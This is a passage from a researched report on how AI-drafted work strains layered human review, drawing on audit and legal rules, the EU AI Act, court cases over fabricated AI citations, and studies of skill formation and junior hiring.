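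These figures are the researchers' summary of what people told them, not a measurement. A reversal in shares would not prove that each review takes longer. Suppose a report once took a creator eight hours and a reviewer two. If AI cuts the creator's time to half an hour and the reviewer still takes two hours, the reviewer's share rises from 20 to 80 per cent without any extra work. But if the creator now produces four reports instead of one, the reviewer needs eight hours.

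Tate and Yang describe reviews becoming longer and more frequent. A creator can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the reviewer then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. Managers also expect more from fewer people. One manager at a large multinational wanted to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go", much like the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

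### AI use that reviewers do not see

Reviewers may also not know which drafts AI wrote. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report on a survey they helped to run of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. The table uses the fuller results published by KPMG (2025), which worked on the survey with the University of Melbourne. Its percentages cover only employees who use AI at work.

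| What employees said they had done | At least rarely | At least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 61% | 42% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 55% | 39% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 42% |
| Put less effort into work because they could rely on AI | 72% | 51% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 56% | 31% |

Lockey and Gillespie quote the figures in the first column, which include people who answered "rarely", so someone who hid their use of AI once counts the same as someone who hides it every week. The survey does not show how many drafts contain undisclosed AI text, or whether employees were hiding it from a reviewer, a client or a colleague. However, people may have under-reported behaviour they thought looked bad, even though the survey was anonymous.

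Despite these limits, the results make it risky for a reviewer to assume that an unlabelled draft is a person's own work. Company records may not help, because 70 per cent of the employees who used AI used free public tools, compared with 42 per cent who used tools from their employer. Bans do not seem to solve the problem either. Uploading company information to public tools and similar breaches were most common among employees who said that their organisation had banned generative AI (67 per cent), and least common where there was no policy (33 per cent). This is partly because a policy creates more rules to break, and some organisations may have introduced bans after finding misuse.

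Employees have reasons to hide their use of AI. Lockey and Gillespie cite a survey by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab in which 40 per cent of American workers said that in the past month colleagues had sent them "workslop", AI-generated content that looks good but does little to advance the task. Recipients spent almost two hours dealing with each instance, and many came to see the sender as less reliable and trustworthy. Recipients may sometimes have mistaken a colleague's own poor writing for AI's. But if people judge colleagues this way, a junior employee who discloses that a draft was made with AI takes a risk they could avoid by hiding it.

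Seniors may also be losing the information they get from juniors' questions. About half of the employees in the 47-country survey said they at least sometimes used AI instead of involving other people. When a junior asks AI instead of a senior, the senior doesn't learn from the question which parts of the job were difficult.

### Scarce judges or signatories

One reading of this evidence is that seniors who can tell a sound draft from an unsound one gain power, because AI makes drafts plentiful and good judgment scarce. The other is that seniors' authority becomes only formal, because they approve work they have neither the time nor the information to judge.

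The seed sorters best support the first reading. Their employer had taken away their main decision, yet colleagues came to depend on them more. But they had images to study, field results to compare them with, and colleagues who complained when an explanation was too vague. The loan consultants had only a page of reasons they did not understand and customers who seldom came back. A senior reviewer could have resources like the seed sorters', such as source documents, later outcomes and questions from clients.

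The same person can have real authority over some work and only formal authority over the rest. Suppose a partner receives 20 AI drafts a week, needs two hours to examine each one properly and has ten hours for review. She can examine five and must sign or delay the other 15. If she signs them all, she has real authority over only a quarter of the work. Her position is stronger if she can choose the five drafts that matter most, but she may choose the wrong ones if she relies on juniors who have not understood the drafts to flag them.

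Scarcity also helps reviewers only if the organisation cannot proceed without their agreement. Tate and Yang warn that overloaded experts may resign and that less experienced colleagues, who are readier to trust AI, may replace them and sign more quickly. The organisation would still have a reviewer with the right to object. Audit firms have less freedom to make such replacements, because the final reviewer must be competent to have led the audit. A consultancy can usually decide whose approval is enough.

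Some authority may move outside the review chain. The recruiters influenced managers by helping to design a report. In the consulting study, the specialists mostly advised on choices that a firm makes once for everybody, such as which tasks to give AI and which model to use. Whoever makes these choices affects every draft before a reviewer sees it, without signing any of them.

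## Rules, court decisions and incidents on who answers for errors

Professional rules usually name someone who must answer for a piece of work and leave that person to arrange the checking. Auditors and lawyers work under such rules, and the European Union has adopted similar ones for some AI systems. Several court cases from 2025 are unusually informative about how errors got past the people responsible, because the lawyers had to tell a judge who had drafted, read and signed each document.

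### Audit standards

The PCAOB's standards on supervision and quality review, AS 1201 and AS 1220, apply in the same way however the team drafted its workpapers. AS 1215 requires the file to show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. An inspector can use this record to judge each person by their own contribution, which Bovens considers the fairest method. But AS 1215 does not specifically require the file to show which parts AI wrote, so a junior's initials may appear beside an analysis they only skimmed.

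The PCAOB has updated its standards for technology-assisted analysis, but CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* points out that the changes do not cover AI specifically or how firms govern their AI tools. Firms assume the older standards allow them to use AI if they validate its output. According to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI*, the regulator is researching whether new technology calls for guidance or new rules.

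Officials have mostly repeated the existing duties. Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE* quotes one who called supervision and review "as fundamental as ever". King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* reports that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, warned that AI may erode auditors' scepticism if firms do not govern it well. He and another board member favoured a "human-in-the-lead" model. In remarks for the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting*, a speaker giving a personal view asked whether the regulator would lead the change or "continue to lag behind". Auditors want more frequent guidance, and Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* describes a proposal from Texas accountants for a "rapid response" group to provide it.

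None of these statements specifies how many AI-drafted workpapers one person can properly review in a day. The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, may come closer to doing so, because it covers how a firm manages quality across all its audits. The board delayed the standard's start by a year to 15 December 2026, according to Accounting Today's *Fireside chat with PCAOB acting chair George Botic*. A summer newsletter from the American Accounting Association (2026) lists proposed amendments to QC 1000, so the requirements may still change.

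### Lawyers' duties to supervise and to check

The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' body, publishes model rules of conduct that most US states have adopted in some form. Its *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies them to generative AI. Under the opinion, which is advisory, lawyers must understand the tools they use and check the output, but how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if experience with a tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. This is sensible if the lawyer checked the earlier output thoroughly, but without those checks, a lack of complaints doesn't show that the output was correct.

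The model rules give each tier of lawyers its own duty. Managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has suitable procedures, which for AI means clear policies and training. Lawyers who directly supervise others must make reasonable efforts to ensure that those people follow the rules. Junior lawyers remain bound by the rules even when they follow instructions. They may rely on a supervisor's reasonable answer to a debatable question of professional duty, but this does not cover whether a cited case exists.

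Under these rules, a supervisor answers for a junior's misconduct only if the supervisor ordered or approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the harm and failed to act. A supervisor who made reasonable arrangements and still missed an error may therefore have done nothing wrong, at least for the purposes of professional discipline.

Courts have a stricter rule about signatures. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments. *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 decision from the federal court for the Northern District of Alabama, quotes the Supreme Court's 1989 description of this duty as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". The Supreme Court held then that judges could penalise the lawyer who signed but not the firm. Under the current rule, the firm normally shares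 responsibility.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess whether a person can repay a loan. These duties don't cover most AI-drafted memos and audit files. Article 14 requires the system's maker to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

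These duties require more than a signature. The German loan consultants would not have met this description of an overseer, because they could not overrule the bank's system and did not understand the reasons for its decisions.

The Act also sets a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera with a database of photographs. Under Article 14, the user may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Where lawmakers consider this disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses.

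The rule's key requirement is that the two people verify the match separately. The Sydney hospital also required its nurses to check separately, but they almost never did. The Act's explanatory text suggests that automatically logging the two verifications in the system could be enough. A log can prove that two people pressed a button, but not that the second would have objected if the first was wrong. Even two conscientious people may both confirm a false match if they compare the same two photographs and the faces look alike.

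The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems have not started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a different way to layer oversight. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many outputs, and a compliance officer enforces laws and contracts. The people in each layer see different evidence. Someone studying a year of loan decisions can tell that the system refuses one group of customers too often, which a clerk reviewing a single refusal cannot. In an audit firm, by contrast, reviewers in the upper tiers mostly read what those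 below them have written.

Gaube and colleagues have not tested whether this framework reduces errors. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for AI language models and found that the literature seldom specifies who reviews the output, what evidence reviewers see and whether they can overrule the output.

### A partner's citations that nobody below him checked

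*Johnson v. Dunn* shows that a senior reviewer can introduce errors into the work under review. Lawyers at Butler Snow were defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's claim. One of them drafted two routine motions and sent them to the two partners who supervised him. One partner added supporting cases he had found with ChatGPT and sent the drafts back. The drafter corrected the typing and grammar, then signed and filed the motions, which contained five false citations.

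The drafter did not know that ChatGPT had supplied the cases. He normally checked his supervisors' changes against the facts but not the law. The other partner, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday evening, looking mainly at the facts and headings, and replied within about 15 minutes. He said he had not read it in detail because his fellow partner had already reviewed it.

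Three lawyers, two of them partners, handled the second motion, and none looked up the case the partner had added. Review chains mostly guard against juniors' mistakes. This team had no routine for checking a senior's additions, and it lost its last chance to catch them because the drafter habitually deferred to his supervisors. The prisoner's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court.

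Judge Anna Manasco found that all three men had acted with recklessness equivalent to bad faith. She reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. The partner who had used ChatGPT asked her to hold only him responsible, but she held that the signer had a duty to check and that the group leader could not assume someone else would.

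She released two other lawyers whose names were on the papers. One had received the drafts by email but had not worked on them. The other knew nothing about the motions and was listed by mistake. The firm had no policy on whose names should appear, so the list of lawyers suggested more review than had taken place.

The judge also released the firm. Since June 2023 it had required written permission to use such tools for research, along with full checks of the results, and the partner admitted breaking this policy. The firm told the judge it still needed to make clear that juniors who sign a document must verify it even when a senior sent it. The policy was sound but had not closed this gap in the team's working habits.

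Opinions on the penalty differ. Above the Law's *Court Kicks Lawyers Off Case After Finding Fake AI Cases In Filings* (2025) welcomed a decision that spared the associates in a profession where blame tends to be passed down to junior lawyers. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* argues for penalties that deter without being excessive.

### An outline that two firms assumed someone had checked

Two law firms worked on a ten-page brief in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), a federal insurance case in California. The lead lawyer, at Ellis George, used AI tools to outline the brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. An associate there turned it into a draft. He verified the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed its lawyers had already checked them.

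A partner at K&L Gates read the draft on a Saturday morning and made general comments. He said in a sworn statement that he had "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that the final stage would include a citation check. Both K&L Gates lawyers said that Ellis George took charge of finalising and filing the brief. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

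Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, thought the brief persuasive enough to look up the cases it cited, but he could not find two of them. When he told the lawyers, they replaced those two citations and sent the brief back within hours with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. In the covering email, the associate thanked him for catching the mistakes. The K&L Gates partner later wrote that he had blamed formatting problems and thought the only errors were the two in Wilner's email.

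Wilner considered this second submission perhaps the worst part of the affair, because by then the lawyers knew that something was seriously wrong with the research. After he formally demanded an explanation, both K&L Gates lawyers checked every citation and found the other errors within three days, a check they had the skill to do before filing.

He threw out the brief and refused the client's request for evidence, though she was not at fault. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them. He called the episode a "collective debacle" but imposed no penalty on any individual, because the lawyers had fully admitted their mistakes and apologised.

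### A barrister, a law centre and a paralegal

*Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) was an English High Court case about housing for a homeless man. A barrister at the end of her training drafted and signed the legal grounds of the claim for Haringey Law Centre, a small charity. Five of the cases she cited did not exist. She also wrote that the law "requires" a council to provide temporary housing during a review, when the Act uses the word "may".

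The charity's chief executive, a solicitor, was responsible for the case, and a paralegal worked under him. They did not check the citations because they relied on specialist barristers and had never imagined that one would cite invented cases. The council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases. After a month of requests for copies, the barrister sent the paralegal a draft reply that treated the errors as minor and refused to explain them. The paralegal passed it to the chief executive, who answered, "You can send it, but change 'me' to 'we' and 'I' to 'we'".

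His two changes made the barrister's evasive reply the whole team's position. His review was clearly nominal, because he had been told the cases could not be found and did not look for them himself. The first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and required both to be referred to their regulators.

The High Court then considered whether anyone had committed contempt of court. The barrister denied using AI, and the judges did not establish where the fake cases came from. They thought she had either included them deliberately or used AI and lied about it. Either would be contempt, but they decided not to start proceedings, partly because some facts would be hard to settle and partly because others might have failed in training and supervising her. The barrister said nobody had checked her written work, but her chambers disputed her account of how it supervised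 her.

The judges also said that a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research must check it, just as they would check a trainee's work. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers do this, even if they never see a particular document themselves, and courts in later cases will ask whether they took those steps. This makes leaders answerable for the checking process, a responsibility that Butler Snow's leaders largely avoided by pointing to a written policy.

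### A refunded report and a corrected draft that nobody filed

Much less information comes out about incidents outside the courts. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm produced a report for the federal employment department on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would repay part of the fee.

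A corrected version disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model, and the department stated that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. Neither the refund nor the corrections showed who had drafted or reviewed the false references, who had approved the report, which tier had failed or whether any individual faced consequences.

In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, Karl Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, describes a Florida case, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*. The lawyer told the appeal court that he had found and removed invented cases from an AI-generated draft, but that the uncorrected version was filed. If his account is right, review caught the errors but they still reached the court, and another tier of review would have helped only if it had checked the version about to be filed.

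The table compares the cases in which the review itself failed.

| Case | Source of the errors | Who passed them on | Who found them | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Partner using ChatGPT | Lawyer who drafted and filed; group leader | Opposing lawyers | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the bar |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | Lead lawyer's AI outline | Associate and partner at second firm | Retired judge handling the dispute | Two firms paid $31,100 |
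| *Ayinde v. Haringey* | Trainee barrister; use of AI unproven | Solicitor at the law centre | Opposing solicitor | Barrister and law centre paid £2,000 each; referrals to regulators |
| Deloitte Australia | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | University academic | Partial refund |

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would respond to a series of outages by adding a tier of review, with junior and mid-level engineers needing a senior engineer's approval for changes they had made with AI's help. The newspaper quoted an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, about the company website's poor availability. A staff briefing linked a "trend of incidents" partly to such changes.

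Amazon denies having such a sign-off rule, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026). The company says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI-written code caused none of them. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as fact and does not mention the denial.

The two accounts might be compatible if managers discussed a rule without adopting it, or adopted it for only some teams, but neither Amazon nor the Financial Times has confirmed this. Nobody has published outage figures from before and after a change in review. The episode therefore cannot show whether senior approval makes AI-assisted code safer, although people may well cite it as an example of a large company concluding that it does.

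### Why public cases exaggerate failure

Outsiders found the errors in every case in the table. Public cases consist almost entirely of failures, because courts do not hear about a citation to an invented case if a reviewer catches it before filing. Nobody knows how many sound documents passed through similar chains of review, so these cases cannot be used to calculate an escape rate or to conclude that internal review never works.

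After the *Johnson* hearing, Butler Snow paid another firm to examine the same lawyers' earlier work. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated citations. The team had mostly avoided the problem despite weak checking, probably because its lawyers reused material from earlier cases and rarely used AI for research. A review chain can therefore look reliable for years because its drafts contain few errors, then fail when the drafts start coming from a less reliable source.

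The cases also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. An opponent can show in minutes that a cited case does not exist, but proving that a lawyer negligently omitted a case is much harder, so omissions seldom lead to penalties. Errors in legal work are also more likely to be found, because the other side has a strong motive to look for them. A consultant's report may have no opponent, and Deloitte's errors came out because an academic who knew the subject happened to read its report.

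Hopkins describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. Rereading the transcripts would not have exposed them as false. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 differences and contacted the transcriber, who had not certified the documents.

### Too many hands to blame anyone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to a serious bad outcome, each may have done too little for anyone to blame them. Bovens describes a more practical version of the problem, in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what.

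Deloitte's report fits the practical version. Deloitte answered for the errors by returning money, but the public could not judge the individuals involved. In the court cases, sworn statements and emails made it possible to judge individuals. The High Court could clear the paralegal in *Ayinde* only because it saw internal emails that the first judge had not.

*Lacey* comes closest to Thompson's version. The associate trusted a firm he knew and the partner trusted the final check, and both assumptions were fairly ordinary. But the lead lawyer had hidden the outline's origins from people who relied on it, which Wilner called plainly wrong. Wilner spared the individuals out of leniency, not because their contributions were too small to count.

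Judge Manasco avoided the problem in *Johnson* by refusing to divide the duty. The drafter and the group leader each had to make sure the motion was truthful, and neither one's failure reduced the other's duty. This works well for assigning blame afterwards but does not ensure that anyone checks beforehand, because each of the three can still assume that another has done so. Meta's code reviewers started sooner when the company named one of them. A law firm could likewise name one person to look up every citation in the final version, while all the signers remain answerable to the court.

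### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite danger is that an organisation finds someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, blaming this person protects the reputation of the system and its builders. Her examples include accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where public accounts focused more on operators' mistakes than on confusing equipment.

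The lawyers in *Johnson* and *Lacey* do not fit this description well. They could have looked up each case in a legal database in minutes, and nothing forced them to use the AI's output. Courts and professional bodies had been warning about invented cases for two years. In *Johnson*, the most junior person did not receive the heaviest criticism, and the two associates were not sanctioned.

The paralegal in *Ayinde* fits much better. The "cosmetic errors" reply went out in her name, although the barrister had written it and the solicitor had approved it. The Law Gazette named her in its report of the first hearing, wrongly calling her a solicitor and attributing the reply to her. Two months later the High Court found that she was "not at fault in any way". Without the emails, she might never have cleared her name. Here people shielded other people rather than a machine, but the effect on the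 person nearest to the document was the same.

The barrister's case is harder to judge. She signed the document, could have checked it online for free, and gave explanations that the judges did not accept. But if she was right that nobody had supervised her, the people who were supposed to train her and check her work had left her to work alone, and they can be at fault too.

An office could create a true moral crumple zone without any misconduct. The partner with 20 AI drafts a week and time to examine five would be in one if her firm penalised her for errors in the other 15. She would have the formal power to refuse, but refusing would hold up most of the work. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

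The release of Butler Snow carries a milder form of this risk. If a written warning is enough to protect a firm, its cheapest policy is to forbid unchecked AI use, keep the same deadlines and leave individuals to answer for the resulting errors. The *Lacey* order gives firms more reason to fix their procedures, because the firms had to pay, but it gives individual lawyers less reason to check, since the court penalised none of them. The two decisions may still be consistent, because the judges exercised their discretion on different records.

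### Whether naming an overseer makes a system safer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections can introduce new mistakes and biases. Green concludes that requiring a human overseer may do harm, because it reassures the public and allows agencies to adopt flawed systems they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can then blame the overseer.

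Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the system came into use. The same test could also apply to a law firm or consultancy. A firm that planned to rely on senior sign-off for AI drafts would first have to show that its seniors catch realistic errors in the time they have.

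The main reply to Green is that naming a signatory gives that person a reason to check. In the Berlin experiments, people checked more when they expected feedback on their own performance. The Supreme Court relied on a similar idea when it insisted on personal responsibility for a signature. If a rule names nobody, each person in the chain could expect someone else to do the checking.

The cases give this reply only limited support. The lawyer who signed the *Johnson* motions knew he was answerable for them but still did not look up the cases his supervisor had added. The lawyers in *Lacey* had a much stronger reason to check, because the retired judge had warned them, but they fixed only what he had pointed out. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports a judge's complaint that a lawyer at a large firm had persisted even after the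 court and other parties repeatedly pointed out serious flaws.

Penalties may fail partly because they are small. Suppose a lawyer thinks that filing an unchecked brief carries a 1 per cent chance of a $2,000 fine. The average cost is $20, far less than an hour of the lawyer's time is worth. Judge Manasco reasoned that modest fines could not be working when there were so many cases to cite, so she removed the lawyers from the case instead. But the number of cases could rise because more lawyers use AI, even if each has become more careful. Heavier penalties also do little to influence someone who sees no risk. Neither the *Johnson* drafter nor the K&L Gates associate knew that AI had produced the citations.

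There is better evidence that exposure of errors changes procedures. Haringey Law Centre now requires its staff to check every citation from any barrister, and Butler Snow promised to confirm the existence, accuracy and relevance of each citation before filing. These are specific tasks a person can carry out, unlike a general instruction to oversee AI. They also take time, which is a difficulty for a charity with few staff and many cases.

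Green's objection therefore applies more strongly to some kinds of review than to others. A signatory with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, so it is fair to hold them answerable for it. A partner asked to vouch for an AI forecast of a market ten years ahead has no comparable source to check, and the main effect of the signature is that the client knows whom to blame. Hopkins suggests that any organisation claiming human review as a safeguard should test whether reviewers catch realistic failures under normal working conditions, and should attach each approval to a particular version of the document. These steps would supply some of the evidence Green wants and still leave a named person with a reason to check.

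## Employment data and learning studies on careers

A test with planted errors can show a firm which of its reviewers are competent today, but the firm will also need competent reviewers in ten years. Several researchers fear that AI will cut off the supply of such reviewers. They argue that people learn to review work by first preparing it. If AI takes over the preparation, firms will hire fewer juniors or give them less practice. As today's seniors leave, too few people will be able to tell whether a draft is sound. Catalini and colleagues, whose model includes this effect, call it the Missing Junior Loop.

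The model assumes that routine work produces expertise. Experiments and field studies can test that assumption, while payroll records and CVs can show what has happened to hiring. Nobody can yet observe the predicted shortage of reviewers, because generative AI has been in wide use for less than four years.

### Preparing work before reviewing it

The most direct evidence comes from Carrasco's dissertation, in which students who had first prepared an audit test found more mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed. A little practice seems to help immediately, but this result doesn't show whether years of it teach the judgment that firms want from managers.

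Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) is based on two years of observing surgical training at five sites and on interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, trainees learned by assisting and gradually took over more of the operation. In robotic surgery, they had much less to do, because the senior surgeon could control the instruments from a console without their help. Only a minority became competent with the robot. They specialised in it early, rehearsed away from the operating theatre, and took on operations near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the rules required.

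Beane's study is ethnographic, so it explains how trainees lost chances to practise but gives no effect size. The closest office equivalent is a partner who prompts AI directly instead of asking a junior for a draft. A junior who runs the AI tool still has something to do, and may learn more than a trainee watching a robot. Beane's *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* extends the argument to other professions and says it is not too late to preserve this way of learning.

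### Coaching through review

Juniors also learn from the comments on their work. *Coaching Today's Auditors* cites earlier research in which audit supervisors spent up to 30 per cent of their time on review and about a fifth of that on coaching. That is at most about two and a half hours of coaching in a 40-hour week.

The paper reports an experiment on what makes reviewers coach. The participants were 132 audit seniors at one international firm, who averaged almost three years' experience. Each reviewed a staff auditor's search for unrecorded liabilities, which are bills the client owed but had left out of its accounts. The file contained three planted errors. The researchers varied whether the staff auditor worked in the reviewer's own office or abroad, and whether the staff auditor was likely to be on the same audit next year. Two former audit managers then read each reviewer's comments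 and rated, from 1 to 10, how much effort the reviewer had put into developing the staff auditor. A probing question scored higher than a plain request for a correction.

Reviewers felt closer to local preparers than to those abroad (3.35 compared with 2.10 on a seven-point scale). They also expected to benefit more from coaching someone who would return than someone who would not (6.83 compared with 5.89 out of 10). In the researchers' analysis, feeling closer and expecting to benefit both made reviewers more eager to help the preparer, and more eager reviewers wrote more instructive comments.

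Reviewers who coached more also found more of the errors. An increase of one standard deviation in the coaching score went with an increase of 0.35 standard deviations in errors found. Coaching may not be the cause, since a conscientious reviewer may do both, and finding an error gives the reviewer something to coach about. There was no sign that coaching distracted reviewers from checking, but those who coached more took longer to check, and a reviewer with a growing number of AI drafts could easily drop the coaching first.

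Seniors may also have less incentive to coach juniors when AI writes the draft. A senior explains a mistake to a junior partly to avoid correcting it again next year. If the senior thinks the model made the mistake, explaining it may seem pointless, and fixing it is quicker. No experiment has tested whether this happens. Staff turnover already limits the incentive to coach, because people who were not on the team the year before charge about half of all audit hours, according to research that the paper cites.

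### Learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested in an experiment whether people learn less when AI helps with unfamiliar work. They did the research through Anthropic, which sells AI tools. The participants were 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had access to a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

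The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper rounds this differently, to 17 per cent, and Anthropic gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent. The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone from the group without AI would outscore someone from the AI group about 70 per cent of the time. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

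The widest gap was on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose faults in code. Reviewers need this skill. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
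|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33 per cent, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people who had no AI. So using AI does not have to prevent learning. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

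Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so it did not measure what they remembered a month later. Although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, more than half had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, which suggests that senior developers who use AI for unfamiliar work may also fail to learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, because a person directing an agent does not have to work out what to ask at each step.

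*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved some puzzles alone, then some with simulated AI help available on request, then more alone. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. People asked more often when help cost them less. Because participants chose when to ask, part of the difference may come from other differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

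Outside the laboratory, employers have trouble telling who is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce limits on AI. Yao linked its users to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results are consistent with the idea that qualifying for these contests selects people who use AI alongside practice rather than instead of it. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI's help even though only one of them could have done it alone, and a senior who judges juniors by their finished drafts has trouble seeing that difference.

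*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding learning at scale, because the available data as a whole has a gap. Records of AI use cover millions of people but show them applying skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure new skills, but only in small groups over short periods.

### Junior hiring

Payroll data show more clearly how many young people firms employ. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about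 10 per cent in the other three-fifths. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations is about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81).

Most of the 19 per cent gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving, and part of it reflects growth in other jobs, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers in these jobs lost them. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work.

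Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these facts as descriptive, without claiming that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the level of education each occupation requires. This could mean that something other than AI has affected graduate jobs, or that AI affects employment because it is good at what graduates learn from books. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the sample has a larger share of large firms and AI-exposed jobs than the economy as a whole.

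Google economists instead blamed interest rates for the gap, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Remote work is a rival explanation that is harder to dismiss where training is concerned. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and a firm may hesitate to hire a beginner if nobody will be nearby to help. Remote work could therefore reduce both hiring and coaching even without AI. This is plausible because the auditors coached distant preparers less, although those preparers were in another country. The ADP gap persists after Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for remote work, partly using data from Lambert and Schindler (2026). But these data describe whole occupations, so they cannot show whether the firms that stopped hiring juniors were the ones whose senior staff had stayed at home.

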